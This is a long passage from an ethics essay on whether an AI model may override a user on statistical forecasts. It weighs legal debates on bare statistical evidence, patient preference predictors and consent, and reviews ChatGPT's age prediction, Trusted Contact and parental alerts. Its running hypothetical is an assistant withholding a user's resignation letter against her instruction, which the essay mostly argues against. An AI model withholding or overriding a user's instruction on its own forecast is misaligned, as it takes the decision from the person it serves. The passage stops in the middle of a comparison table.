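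Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, answers Wang and colleagues with a case from the 1920s. The sociologist Ernest Burgess scored Illinois prisoners on 21 yes-or-no factors, such as whether they had held a job, and added up the points. One of the 68 men with at least 16 points reoffended after release, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five. Burgess's forecasts were at least as accurate as those of two prison psychiatrists, and he hoped that using them would make parole more generous and less political.

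But Recht also thinks that judging forecasts by their average success favours the formula, because a rule built from past averages is close to the best possible answer by that standard. A doctor or judge may care about benefits that the average leaves out, and the person affected cares more about her own case than about the average.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that fixed rules are often crude and untested, and that organized groups can lobby for favourable categories. Adding human review to a model may not help much either. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) reports a college admissions experiment in which reviewers' decisions didn't systematically depend on which of two models' scores they saw. This result eases one concern about models that disagree, but it doesn't show that the reviewers were catching mistakes. By the paper's own account, Wang and colleagues'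 broader argument remains unanswered.

These replies are strongest when someone has to make a decision about another person. A judge must release or detain a defendant, so it matters whether an algorithm would choose better. But if the assistant doesn't decide about the letter, the user does, and she isn't one of the professionals whom formulas have outperformed.

### When individual forecasts are worth their cost

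Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, ask whether an office looking for people in need should improve its forecasts or check more people. They used records of about 275,000 German jobseekers to predict how long each would be out of work. The model's R² was 0.15, and about 15% of unemployment spells lasted more than a year.

About 150 of every 1,000 jobseekers become long-term unemployed. If the office checks the 250 people with the worst forecasts, it finds about 84 of those 150. To find three-quarters of them, it has to check about 400 people. With a model like this one, checking more people usually helps more than a comparable improvement in R². Better forecasts matter most when the existing forecasts have almost no predictive power or are already close to perfect. A small decision tree that fits on one sheet of paper did nearly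 as well as the full model, finding 1% to 8% fewer of the people in need.

This calculation assumes that checking someone unnecessarily does no harm, which is reasonable when the check is an interview with a caseworker. But if the office had overridden those 250 people's choices instead, 166 of the overrides would have been mistakes, so an assistant can't make up for a weak forecast by overriding more people.

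Offices can also skip individual forecasts and help whole neighbourhoods or schools. Using a 2024 model, Ali Shirali, Rediet Abebe and Moritz Hardt found that individual targeting does better only when neighbourhoods are fairly equal and the budget is large. If most poor families live in a few places, an office can reach them without paying to assess each one. *Who Pays the RENT?* (2025) replies that once outreach costs are included, individual targeting reaches many more at-risk households when need is spread out.

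The answer also depends on what the office is trying to achieve. In *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems*, Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues (2026) simulated a cash programme using data on 4,694 Ethiopian households. When they measured success by how many poor households received money, the best plan was to expand the programme and the data collection together. When they kept the same households and costs but gave more weight to helping the very poorest, it was better to spend much of the initial budget on data.

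The two sides have also begun to work together. All four critics of predictive optimization, along with Perdomo and Recht, co-wrote the paper by Liu and colleagues on connecting prediction with intervention.

### Which assistant behaviours meet the definition

| What the assistant does | Predictive optimization? |
|---|---|
| Withholds a letter because it predicts that this user will regret it | Yes |
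| Calls the police because it predicts that this user will attempt suicide | Yes |
| Offers a helpline because a message expresses suicidal thoughts | No, it is judging what the message says now |
| Refuses a category of request to everyone | No, it makes no forecast about an individual |
| Holds every resignation letter for an hour | No, for the same reason |
| Shows its figures to everyone who is resigning, then sends the letter | No, the user decides |

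A harder case is a language model that nobody trained to forecast regret, but which predicts from the letter that the user will be sorry and stalls. It meets all three conditions because it uses machine learning to predict her future and acts on the prediction. But nobody optimized or even measured the accuracy of that forecast, so it is harder to defend than the 80% forecast.

Behaviour that falls outside the definition can still be wrong, as Wang and colleagues say of algorithms in general. A rule that holds every letter for an hour, for example, is paternalistic towards users who don't want the delay. But a user can learn about that rule before she relies on the assistant, and then argue against it or choose a different product, whereas she can't plan around a forecast she has never seen.

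### Whether asking the user helps

A conversation helps most with appeals. The assistant can tell the user about its 80% forecast before it acts, she can mention her savings and job offer, and it can lower the forecast to 45% within seconds. That weakens the argument that proper appeals would cancel out what automation saves. Still, the assistant would be judging an appeal against its own decision, and she can't inspect the records it relies on. It would be fairer to give her the final say, but then the assistant could no longer intervene against her wishes.

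Asking her can also reveal what she wants from the next year, which reduces the mismatch between satisfaction ratings and her own goals. Her plans may improve the forecast, as people's intentions improved forecasts of births. If she says her industry has changed since the assistant collected its records, the assistant has reason to trust the 80% figure less, but it still won't have a better one. She can describe what staying would be like, but her description doesn't show how people like her fare when someone stops them from leaving.

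Errors could become more unequally distributed, because users who write fluently or know which facts matter may find it easier to avoid an override by arguing their case than others in the same position.

Gaming would almost certainly get worse. Suppose people learn that the assistant sends letters for those who have savings and another offer. If all 1,000 people with the broad profile claim to have both, 800 of them, or 80%, will still do worse. The assistant then can't distinguish the user's true claim from false ones, so it withholds her letter. It could ask for proof, but she would have to show it her bank balance and new contract to get her own letter sent.

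## Whether statistical evidence can justify overriding a person

A better assistant could avoid most of the flaws that critics find in predictive optimization. Suppose this one does, and that it compares the user with people who match her in every recorded respect, 99% of whom were less satisfied after resigning. A trial has also shown that few such people are less satisfied if they stay, so the assistant withholds her resignation letter.

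She could object that she belongs to the other 1%, or that the decision was hers even if she would have regretted it. As forecasts improve, fewer users can truthfully make the first objection. Better forecasts don't answer the second, which Fahmy's Kantian would make even to an assistant that could predict the future perfectly.

Legal philosophers have spent decades on a complaint that falls somewhere between these two. They ask whether figures about a group, however high, are the wrong kind of evidence to use against one of its members. If so, going from 80% to 99% wouldn't justify withholding the letter, but another kind of evidence might.

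### The gatecrasher and the blue bus

In *Sensitivity, Causality, and Statistical Evidence in Courts of Law*, Blome-Tillmann adapts a well-known example from the philosopher Jonathan Cohen. The organizers of a rodeo counted 1,000 people in the seats, but only 300 had paid. They sue John, whom they photographed in the stands. They issued no tickets, so he can't prove that he paid.

In an American or British civil case, the organizers need to show only that their claim is more likely than not. The figures about the crowd make it 70% likely that John climbed the fence, yet Blome-Tillmann expects a court to find in John's favour. If a police officer testified that she saw him climb it, the court would probably find against him, even if her testimony also made it only 70% likely that he had. The figures about the crowd are bare statistical evidence, which is evidence about a person that consists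 only of how often something holds in a group they belong to.

One explanation is that the organizers could use the same figures to win against everyone in the stands, including the 300 who paid. But the puzzle also arises when only one case is possible. In *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge*, Enoch, Spectre and Fisher (2012) imagine a bus that injures someone. If a witness who is right about 70% of the time says the bus belonged to the Blue Bus Company, courts will accept her word. If there is no witness but the company owns 70% of the buses in the area, they usually won't hold it liable.

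Ross reports in *Recent work on the proof paradox* that mock jurors share this reluctance, though legal scholars disagree about how consistently real courts reject such evidence. British courts have held employers responsible for asbestos-related diseases based on risk figures, because a victim who worked for several firms can rarely show which one's asbestos caused the illness. Some American courts have divided liability for a carcinogenic drug among its manufacturers according to their market shares. In both situations, insisting on better evidence would have left the victims without compensation. The assistant has less excuse for relying on statistics, since it can get better evidence by asking the user.

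### Evidence with a causal link

Thomson (1986), in *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, replaces the bus with a taxi. A weaving cab forces Mrs. Smith off the road on a night when Red Cab operates six of every ten cabs in town. Thomson thinks people hesitate to hold Red Cab liable because this figure has no causal connection to the accident.

A witness who said the cab looked red would supply a connection, because being red explains looking red. News that Red Cab's party for its drivers had turned into a drunken brawl that evening would also supply one, because the party would help explain the accident. Statistics can supply one too. If a firm's workforce differs sharply in race from the local population, an intention to discriminate would explain both the difference and the firm's refusal to hire a particular applicant.

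Thomson thinks the link matters because without it a belief is correct only by luck. Suppose Bert holds five of the 100 tickets in a lottery. Alfred tells him, "I know you are going to lose," and Bert throws his tickets away. Bert can rightly complain even if none of them would have won, because Alfred was relying only on the odds, which Bert already knew. Someone who says "I know" offers a kind of guarantee, and the more the listener stands to lose by relying on it, the surer the speaker has to be. Thomson applies a similar demand to juries, whose verdicts impose losses on defendants.

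On this view, the assistant may tell the user that most people with her profile regret resigning, because that is all the records show. But withholding the letter is like throwing away Bert's tickets for him.

The assistant can't have evidence like the witness's, because the user's next year hasn't happened yet and can't have caused anything in the assistant's records. It could have evidence like the drunken party, such as news that her new employer is about to go bankrupt, which would be likely to cause a bad year.

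### Sensitivity to the truth

Enoch and his co-authors propose a different test, which they also explain with a lottery. A woman has a one-in-a-million chance of winning. After the draw, before she hears the result, she can be almost certain that she has lost, but she doesn't know it. Another woman had a one-in-a-thousand chance and has since checked the winning numbers in a newspaper. Allowing for misprints, the chance that she has won is also one in a million, yet most people would say that she knows she has lost.

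The two women would have believed different things if they had won. The newspaper would probably have printed the second woman's numbers, and she would have changed her mind, while the first woman would still have thought she had lost. Enoch and colleagues call a belief sensitive if the person would probably not have held it had it been false. A court that relies on the police officer's testimony has a sensitive belief that John didn't pay, because she probably wouldn't have testified against him if he had. A court that relies on the crowd figures would have found against him even if he had paid.

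The assistant's belief that the user will have a worse year isn't sensitive if it comes from her broad profile alone. Of the 1,000 past users with that profile, 200 were fine after resigning, and an assistant that blocked everyone with the profile would have stopped all 200. If it had asked about savings and job offers, and sent the resignation letters of people who had both, it would have stopped only 90 of those 200. Asking makes its beliefs depend more on how people's lives are going, though still not very much.

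### Two awkward gatecrashers

Blome-Tillmann offers counterexamples to both accounts. In one, Sarah is on her way to the pub when she sees people climbing into a stadium, and she joins them. The only evidence against her is a photograph of her inside and the fact that 70% of the crowd didn't pay. If she hadn't gatecrashed, she would have been in the pub and nobody would have sued her, so the court's belief is sensitive. But the evidence against her seems no better than the evidence against John.

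Hannah is the first person to climb the rodeo fence, and the others copy her. If she had not gatecrashed, nobody would have, and the court would not believe that she did. The court's belief is therefore sensitive, and her gatecrashing also caused the figures that the organizers use against her.

| Evidence | Sensitive belief? | Did the gatecrashing cause the evidence? | Seems enough for liability? |
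|---|---|---|---|
| An officer saw John climb the fence | yes | yes | yes |
| 70% of the crowd with John didn't pay | no | no | no |
| 70% of the crowd with Sarah didn't pay | yes | no | no |
| 70% of the crowd with Hannah didn't pay | yes | yes | no |

These cases depend on facts the court doesn't have, namely that Sarah was heading for the pub and that Hannah went first. If someone testified that Hannah went first, the organizers would no longer need the figures. A defender of either account could therefore require the court to have some reason to believe the connection exists. Thomson comes close to this when she asks whether the available facts supply or suggest a causal explanation. Enoch and his co-authors claim only that sensitivity matters in enough of the central cases, and Enoch and Spectre maintain in *Sensitivity, safety, and the law* (2019) that their account can handle the counterexamples.

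Blome-Tillmann also objects that an innocent person has no guilt that could have caused anything, so on Thomson's account a court could never have individual evidence against someone innocent. This seems unfair to Thomson, who says that evidence of the right kind can mislead, as when someone disguises a truck as a cab.

The philosopher Martin Smith offers a third test, which Ross also discusses. Evidence gives a belief the kind of support a verdict needs if a mistake would call for an explanation. If the officer was wrong about John, people would want to know whether she was lying or had poor eyesight. No explanation would be needed if the crowd figures were wrong about him, because three people in ten did pay. The test may be too strict, since it would rule out a DNA match found by searching a database, even if the chance of a coincidental match were one in ten million.

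The assistant's original forecast fails all three tests. Age and salary don't explain why a particular user's year will go badly, the assistant would have made the same forecast if her year were going to go well, and nobody would be surprised if she turned out to be one of the 20%.

### Whether accuracy should come first

Failing these tests might not matter. Enoch and his co-authors ask readers to choose the legal system under which their children will live. One convicts only on evidence that meets the philosophers' standards, while the other uses whatever evidence is most accurate and convicts fewer innocent people. They think choosing the first would be a kind of fetishism. *Does Legal Epistemology Rest on a Mistake?*, a later paper Enoch co-wrote, returns to this theme under the name "knowledge-fetishism".

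Their own reason for distrusting bare statistics is practical. If a court will find against John whether or not he paid, the law gives him less reason to pay. Ross replies that people might instead have a reason to collect evidence in their own favour, such as proof of purchase when buying a television during a riot. Ross adds that the argument wouldn't rule out every use of statistics. Similarly, if the assistant blocks everyone with the broad profile, a user can't improve her chances of getting her letter sent by saving money and finding another job first. This point isn't very strong, since she has plenty of other reasons to do both.

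A welfarist could adapt the thought experiment by asking parents to choose between two assistants for their daughter, one that never acts on bare statistics and one that does whenever this makes users better off on average. Unlike a court, though, an assistant doesn't have to find for one side or the other. However accurate it is, it could tell the daughter everything it has learned and still send her letter.

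### Loans, eye tests and stolen phones

*Statistical evidence and algorithmic decision-making* (Holm, 2023) extends the legal argument to algorithms. Suppose a bank should lend to anyone with a full-time job. An applicant is entitled to the loan because she has the job, and a high probability of having one isn't enough. So Holm thinks the bank must be justified in believing she has a job before it treats her as someone who does. An algorithm's score shows only how often people with the same features have one. In his view, that frequency can't justify a belief about her, so the bank shouldn't decide on the score alone.

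He uses an example from the philosopher Lara Buchak. Someone leaves a phone in a seminar room with Jake and Barbara and returns to find it gone. If men were ten times as likely as women to steal phones, the odds would be ten to one that Jake took it, a probability of about 91%. It would still be wrong to blame him, because blaming someone requires believing that he did it, and the odds don't justify that belief.

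The argument works better for blame than for loans. A bank can charge more for a riskier loan without believing that the borrower will default. Enoch and his co-authors point out that statistics can make it rational to avoid sandwiches from a deli with a bad record, without requiring a belief about any particular sandwich. The assistant isn't blaming the user either, so its developer could call withholding the letter a sensible bet. But the assistant would be risking the user's job, whereas someone who avoids a sandwich takes the risk herself.

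Also, some algorithms probably produce more than bare statistics. One of Holm's examples is a system that scores photographs of diabetic patients' retinas for signs of eye disease. The disease causes the marks in the photograph, so on Thomson's account this is individual evidence, much like a witness's report. Schmidt, Sesing-Wagenpfeil and Köhl (2023), in *Bare statistical evidence and the legitimacy of software-based judicial decisions*, likewise argue that some probabilities computed by software aren't bare statistical evidence and can meet a court's standard of proof.

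Holm himself finds it hard to accept that hospitals should give up the eye test. He concludes that relying on bare statistics always counts against a decision, but that greater accuracy or efficiency can outweigh this. An institution that relies on them should say openly why it thinks the gain outweighs the objection.

### The right to be treated as an individual

People often put the complaint more plainly, saying that nobody treated them as individuals. Beeghly (2018), in *Failing to Treat Persons as Individuals*, discusses a protest at Dewey's, a Philadelphia lunch counter that in 1965 stopped serving young customers it considered troublemakers. Its staff took this to mean anyone who looked gay or didn't conform to gender norms. More than 150 people joined a sit-in, and protesters handed out leaflets asking the restaurant to consider the worth of individuals and how they behaved. Their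 complaint would have been valid even if these customers had been rowdier than others on average.

It can't always be wrong to judge people by the groups they belong to. Beeghly imagines a five-year-old who loses her mother in a grocery store and asks for help from the first person she sees in a uniform. The child knows nothing about this person except the group they appear to belong to, but she does nothing wrong. We also can't judge people only by facts about them as individuals, because every such judgment relies on generalizations. A court trusts a police officer's eyewitness testimony, for example, because people who are close enough to see something usually report it correctly.

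The philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen thinks that treating someone as an individual means using all the relevant information that is reasonably available, which can include statistics. The assistant fails this test if it ignores the user's savings and job offer in its own records. However, it could pass by collecting everything it can about her, perhaps more easily if it reads her private messages, and then override her anyway.

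Eidelson (2013), in *Treating People as Individuals*, also allows generalizations but connects the requirement to autonomy. Treating a woman as an individual means giving proper weight to what her own choices show about her, and not treating her as incapable of choosing differently from people like her. This better explains what is wrong with withholding the letter. Resigning is one of the choices by which she shapes her life, and the assistant treats it as one more feature she shares with the people in its records.

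Beeghly argues that neither account gives a complete theory of when stereotyping is wrong, though she thinks the complaint still has a smaller role. In the resignation case, the complaint explains why the assistant should have asked the user about her plans, but it doesn't establish that a well-informed assistant could never overrule her.

### What the user says about herself

Suppose the assistant does ask, and lowers its forecast to 45% when the user mentions her savings and job offer. The new figure could be just a statistic about a narrower group, since it still describes other people.

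Thomson's account suggests that it is more than that. Savings and a new job will help cause the user's year to go well, by paying her rent and giving her something to do. They are individual evidence for a good year, just as the drunken party is individual evidence against Red Cab. She could also provide evidence against a good year. If she mentions that her new employer hasn't paid its staff for two months, the assistant has found something like Meehl's broken leg.

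But suppose a language model reads thousands of her messages and finds that people who use certain phrases tend to regret resigning. If nobody can say what those phrases have to do with how her year will go, the finding is as much a bare statistic as her age and salary are, no matter how much of her personal data the model read.

Even evidence about her particular case wouldn't entitle the assistant to withhold the letter. If it learned about the unpaid wages from a news report, the natural response would be to tell her. She has also told it to send the letter, which is an instruction as well as evidence. An assistant that responded by checking how often people who insist turn out to be right would be treating her instruction only as evidence.

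### Patient preference predictors

Doctors sometimes have to treat patients who can't say what they want. If an unconscious patient left an advance directive, a document stating which treatments she would want, they can follow it. Otherwise they usually ask a surrogate, such as her husband, what she would have chosen. In 2000, Smucker and colleagues found that predictions based on the most common preferences were as accurate about elderly patients' choices of life-sustaining treatment as the predictions of the patients' chosen surrogates.

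Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed in 2014 that hospitals could use statistics more systematically, through a patient preference predictor. It would combine surveys of what people want with facts about the patient, such as age and sex, to estimate which treatment that patient would choose.

In *Patient preference predictors and the problem of naked statistical evidence*, Sharadin (2018) describes doctors who have to choose between two treatments for an unconscious man and know nothing about his wishes. They should consider it equally likely that he prefers the first, prefers the second or doesn't mind. Then they learn that he is 34, unmarried and a graduate, and that 90% of such men prefer the first treatment. They can now be 90% confident that he does too. How confident they should be before acting may depend on how ill he is and on whether he left a directive or has a surrogate.

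Sharadin thinks that these predictors face the same problem as the blue bus. He illustrates it with a use that nobody has proposed. A patient's directive refuses palliative care, but 99.94% of people like her want it, so the hospital concludes that she must want it too and gives it to her. She seems to have a serious complaint, but it is hard to identify, because people can be mistaken about their own preferences and the prediction might be more likely than the directive to give her what she really wants.

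Sharadin considers two explanations. The hospital may violate her autonomy by treating her preferences as products of her age and sex, or it may only seem to because people hear an insult that nobody intends. He imagines bringing his dinner host wine instead of beer because he knows she listens to National Public Radio. She may be offended if he gives only that reason, but she has little to complain about once he adds that the network's listeners tend to prefer wine and he wanted to bring something she would like. Sharadin leans towards the second explanation, but he formally concludes only that anyone who objects to bare statistics in court should object to them here as well.

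His argument assumes that the patient wrote the directive only to get the care she prefers. He thinks it would be odd, even fetishistic, to want doctors to follow a directive for its own sake. But plenty of people want to make important decisions themselves, including people who know they make mistakes. A patient like that loses something when the hospital overrules her, even if it has correctly identified the treatment she would have liked.

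Sharadin (2019), in *Should Aggregate Patient Preference Data Be Used to Make Decisions on Behalf...*, also asks which facts a predictor should use and how much weight to give each. If these questions have several reasonable answers, there will be several reasonable predictors. As with the hospital's two readmission models, a patient's treatment could then depend on which predictor the hospital bought.

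In 2024 Brian Earp and colleagues, including Rid and Wendler, proposed a personalized version, a language model trained on material from the patient's own life, such as her messages and earlier medical decisions. This would largely answer the objection about bare statistics. Her values would have shaped both what she wrote and what she would want now, and Thomson counts such a common cause as a causal link.

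It is unclear whether the personalized version would be more accurate. The digital twins that Peng and colleagues tested were barely more accurate than a model given no information about the person. Those studies weren't about medical treatment, though, and past decisions about similar treatments might be more informative. A personalized predictor's errors could also be more convincing, because its answers would sound something like the patient's own.

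### A missing choice and a present one

An unconscious patient can't say what she wants. If the doctors don't use a predictor, they will rely on her husband's guess or their own, so the predictor doesn't replace any decision of hers. In the resignation case, however, the user has just made a decision.

A patient preference predictor also differs from the assistant because it estimates what someone would choose, while the assistant estimates how satisfied its user will be. If the assistant tried to predict the user's choice instead, the best evidence would be her request to send the letter, so the assistant would send it.

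The medical case becomes more relevant if the user can't make the decision properly. Suppose she writes the resignation letter during a manic episode. The assistant might then reasonably consider what she would choose when well, and her earlier messages could help it judge. But it would first need evidence that she is unwell. A forecast that she will regret resigning is not such evidence, because people of sound mind often make decisions they regret.

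### Good prospects and bad outcomes

A welfarist could reply that focusing on the people the assistant wrongs ignores the people it could have helped. If withholding letters prevents bad years, then some users will be miserable because the assistant sent their letters. They are as real as the users who lose a good job because the assistant withheld theirs, and the assistant's respect for their choice may be little comfort to them.

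This is a serious reply, and it is strongest when the harm is severe and irreversible. But a user who saw the figures and resigned anyway has a weaker complaint than one whom the assistant stopped, because the first knowingly took a risk and the second had no say. Someone who thinks that only people's welfare matters will reject this distinction and decide by the size of the benefit.

Contractualists ask whether a policy can be justified to each person it affects, rather than adding up gains and losses. The philosopher Johann Frick illustrates one of their disputes with a virus that will kill a million children unless a government vaccinates them. One vaccine would save every child but leave each with a permanent limp. The other would protect 999 in every 1,000 children completely, but the rest would die.

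If only the final outcomes count, the second vaccine looks unjustifiable, because a child who dies has a stronger complaint than any child with a limp. Frick thinks prospects should count instead. No one knows which children the second vaccine will fail, and a 0.1% risk of death may be better for each child than certain disability. If so, the government can justify the second vaccine to every child beforehand, including the ones who will die.

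The assistant's developer could try the same argument. Among the 1,000 people with the broad profile, withholding every letter lowers the chance of a worse year from 80% to 75%. If that is all anyone knows, the policy improves each person's prospects and was a reasonable risk even for the people it harms.

However, Frick also requires each step of a policy to be justifiable to each person when someone carries it out, which is a problem for the developer. This condition rules out a lottery that would choose a few people for lethal medical experiments, even if the research saved enough lives to improve everyone's prospects. Someone would have to force the chosen people into the laboratory, and couldn't justify doing so to them.

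When the assistant withholds this user's letter, it can already see that she has savings and an offer. For people like her, withholding raises the chance of a worse year from 45% to 75%. The assistant can't justify withholding the letter by pointing out that she would have accepted the policy before anyone looked at her records.

The condition is easier to meet for the other 800 people, whose risk falls from 89% to 75%. But they may still have reasons to reject the policy that are unrelated to satisfaction. The contractualist T. M. Scanlon recognizes, for example, that people have reasons to want what happens to them to depend on their own choices. These reasons matter a great deal to an adult leaving her job, but Frick's example leaves them out because young children don't choose their own vaccines.

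### Consent in advance

The user could give the assistant permission beforehand. Ulysses told his sailors to tie him to the mast and ignore his orders until they had passed the Sirens, and they didn't wrong him by obeying. Some products already depend on this kind of permission. With ChatGPT's Trusted Contact, for example, a user names someone OpenAI may alert.

A user who tells the assistant, "Hold any resignation letter of mine when your forecast is above 80%," has much less to complain about when it does. She has accepted a percentage as a sufficient reason, so she can't easily object that it is only a statistic. She has also chosen who decides, as a patient could by writing in her directive that she would rather have doctors consult a predictor than her brother.

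A person's advance permission can justify an override only if she knows what she is agreeing to. Someone who clicks through the terms of service hasn't agreed to let an assistant block her resignation. She would need to know roughly how often the forecasts are wrong and how long the assistant could hold her letter. The permission also has to cover the situation at hand. If she wanted protection from quitting in a temper, the assistant can't use that permission to stop a resignation she has planned for months.

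A harder problem is that she may change her mind. If she can cancel the arrangement at any moment, it won't stop her when she most wants to resign, but if she can never cancel it, she may end up bound by wishes she no longer holds. As a reasonable compromise, the assistant could honour a cancellation after 24 hours, which is long enough for her to calm down and probably short enough that she wouldn't lose a new job. Gamblers in several countries accept a much stricter rule when they bar themselves from betting for months and can't lift the ban early.

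Predicting that a user would consent is no substitute for asking her. Suppose 95% of users with her profile say in a survey that they would like this protection. That is a good reason to offer it to her, but treating her as though she had accepted would repeat the original mistake of relying on a fact about other people, when the developer could ask her.

In the resignation case, the user never agreed to anything like that. The assistant could send this letter and ask whether she wants it to hold the next one.

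## How AI assistants act on predictions about their users

The resignation case is invented, but ChatGPT already draws conclusions about individual users, and OpenAI acts on them by restricting what those users can do or alerting other people. Only some of these features need the user's permission.

### ChatGPT's age prediction

ChatGPT asks new users for their age, and children have an obvious reason to lie. In January 2026 OpenAI began rolling out a model that estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18. Since August it has moved such accounts into ChatGPT for Teens, a version of the product with extra restrictions. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) and a later help page, OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, describe the process:

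1. **Signals.** The model uses the general topics a user discusses, the times of day she is active, how she uses her account, how long she has had it and the age she gave.
2. **Prediction.** An estimate that she is under 18 can outweigh her stated birth date. If OpenAI isn't confident about her age, it defaults to the more restricted version.
3. **The move.** ChatGPT switches her account automatically. She can keep using it, but with limits on such things as graphic violence, romantic or sexual role play and content that promotes extreme dieting.
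4. **Notice.** She gets an email and a prompt in ChatGPT inviting her to verify her age.
5. **Appeal.** She sends a live selfie or a photo of her government ID to Persona, an outside company. Persona deletes it within seven days and gives OpenAI only her birth date or an estimate of her age. If Persona confirms that she is an adult, ChatGPT lifts the restrictions and stops predicting her age.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks*, reports that OpenAI has strengthened its age-prediction system so that it keeps checking new signals. An adult who has never verified her age could therefore be classified as a teenager later. Teen accounts are also losing access to practical information about weapons and security systems, even when the question looks harmless. This would inconvenience a locksmith whom the system had mistaken for a teenager.

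When the model mistakes an adult for a minor, ChatGPT overrides her decision. It refuses, for her own good, to give her something adults may have, even though she gave her true age. Most people accept some paternalism towards children, and OpenAI means to protect children, but the restriction is still paternalistic towards her.

The evidence of a user's age is better than the assistant's evidence in the resignation case. A 14-year-old asks about algebra homework because she has algebra homework, so on Thomson's account her question is individual evidence of her age, though a teacher might ask the same thing. Age is also a present fact that a user can prove.

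### What OpenAI publishes about its mistakes

According to TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring*, the system was already mistaking adults for teenagers during OpenAI's testing, before the wider rollout, and put more than a few adult subscribers in the teen version. Several objected less to the mistake than to having to prove their age to correct it. "Great way to force people to upload selfies," one wrote on Reddit. They had to disclose private information to get ordinary service, much like a user who has to show the assistant her bank balance before it will send her letter.

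These complaints don't show how common the mistake is. OpenAI acknowledges on its help page that age prediction "is not perfect" but gives no error rate. The only figure comes from a Wall Street Journal story. As The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* summarizes it, the system at times mistook minors for adults in about 12% of cases. At that rate, 12 million of ChatGPT's roughly 100 million weekly users under 18 could be put in the adult version. The figure doesn't cover adults mistaken for minors. If ChatGPT has about 900 million adult users a week, even a 1% error rate would put 9 million of them in the teen version.

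The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the American nonprofit Common Sense Media, also tried to trigger the switch, using several accounts registered as belonging to 19-year-olds. For seven days its testers wrote like younger teenagers, sending about 1,000 prompts on topics such as puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework. The institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* reports that none of the accounts moved to the teen version, even after testers wrote that they were 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged it in its replies.

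A week may be too short for a system that looks for patterns over time, and OpenAI announced its improvements after these tests. Still, a user's statement that she is 13 is much better evidence of her age than the hours when she is active, yet the statement had no visible effect. This lack of effect is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's policy of choosing the safer version when in doubt.

OpenAI is likely to hear more about adults placed in the teen version, who have a reason to appeal, than about 13-year-olds placed in the adult version, who usually have a reason to keep quiet. A teenager's parents can't correct the age either, since OpenAI's *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18* says that only the teenager can verify the age on her account. If OpenAI learned only from appeals, it would keep making age prediction more lenient, whereas a developer who learned only from recorded mistakes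 in the resignation case would keep making the assistant stricter.

### Trusted Contact

Trusted Contact, which OpenAI launched in May 2026, is an opt-in ChatGPT feature for adults. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), a user names one other adult, such as a friend or relative, who has a week to accept. Automated systems then look for signs in the user's conversations that she may be thinking of harming herself. If they find something serious, ChatGPT tells her that OpenAI may notify her contact and suggests ways for her to get in touch first.

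A small team of trained reviewers then looks at the situation, usually aiming to finish in under an hour. If they share the concern, the contact gets a short message saying that self-harm came up in a potentially worrying way and suggesting that they check in with the user. The message contains none of the conversation.

A user who signed up for the alert agreed to it in advance, so it isn't paternalism on the usual definition. She can also remove her contact at any time, even during the crisis she was preparing for. OpenAI doesn't say in its announcement whether removing the contact stops a review that has already begun.

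The warning is useful even when the detector is wrong. If it mistakes a passage from a user's novel for a confession, the user finds out before her sister does and can call her sister to explain. But the announcement doesn't describe any way for the user to make her case to the reviewers. It says that a notification may not always reflect what someone is going through, but not how often that happens.

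### Parental alerts that didn't arrive

Parents who link their account to a teenager's can get similar alerts. The alerts first covered suicide, self-harm and violent activity, and OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) added eating disorders.

The Youth AI Safety Institute tested what triggers an alert to a parent. Its testers created more than a dozen new teen accounts, each linked to a parent account, and posed as four invented teenagers in crisis. One was a 14-year-old who had an abusive father and asked for help planning her suicide. Another was a 16-year-old who was hiding an eating disorder from her family. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour, and all of them included explicit disclosures, but no parent account received an alert.

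The institute did receive four alerts on accounts it had used for weeks of wider testing. Two arrived on one account before the launch of ChatGPT for Teens, three hours and three days after the first serious disclosure. Two arrived on another account after the launch, each within an hour of testing on the topic. The institute concluded that alerts seem to depend on a history of sensitive conversations, not on how alarming any one conversation is.

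OpenAI disputes this. It told the institute that accounts have to be linked for about three hours before alerts work, and it has since added this requirement to its help pages. ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) quotes OpenAI's claim that most of the testing may have finished before parental controls were active. The story also notes that Common Sense Media receives funding from OpenAI, so the group's harsh verdict is hard to attribute to hostility.

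The three-hour delay weakens the institute's explanation, because the accounts with weeks of history had presumably also been linked for weeks. The most useful evidence is from new accounts linked for more than three hours. The institute says there were some but not how many. Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, writes on its behalf that failures occurred "well beyond that window". So the system seems to have missed explicit disclosures, but the tests don't establish why.

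The four alerts don't establish a miss rate either. On the two accounts that received alerts, psychiatrists had judged in advance that 792 of the prompts called for a crisis resource, such as a helpline number. Comparing four alerts with 792 prompts could overstate the misses, because one alert can cover a whole conversation, and a message that calls for a helpline number doesn't always call for telling a parent.

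A second group, the Center for Countering Digital Harm, reached a similar conclusion in a report that Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026) covered in November. The center set up accounts for four fictional 13-year-olds, each in a different country and linked to a parent's account, and tested three subjects: suicide and self-harm, eating disorders, and drug use. According to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT Generated a Zero-Calorie Meal Plan* (2026), the Irish parent account received two alerts, the British one received one, and the American and Canadian ones received none. One account per country is too few to show that the system works better in Ireland. All three alerts were about suicide and self-harm. The lack of alerts about eating disorders looks like a failure, but the lack of alerts about drug use may not be, because OpenAI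 hadn't listed it among the things it alerts parents to.

Both groups looked for missed cases but did not measure how often parents get alerts about teenagers who are fine. The institute did find false alarms in a milder feature, which offers crisis resources in ChatGPT's replies. After the launch, ChatGPT offered a crisis resource in reply to 74% of the prompts that called for one, but also in reply to 27 of 30 questions about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, none of which needed it.

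### How the systems compare

The table includes Facebook's suicide detection system, based on descriptions from its first years, because it is an older example of a company acting on similar inferences.

| | Age prediction | Trusted Contact | Parental alerts | Facebook's system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the company infers | user is under 18 | adult may harm herself | teenager is at serious risk | user may be suicidal |
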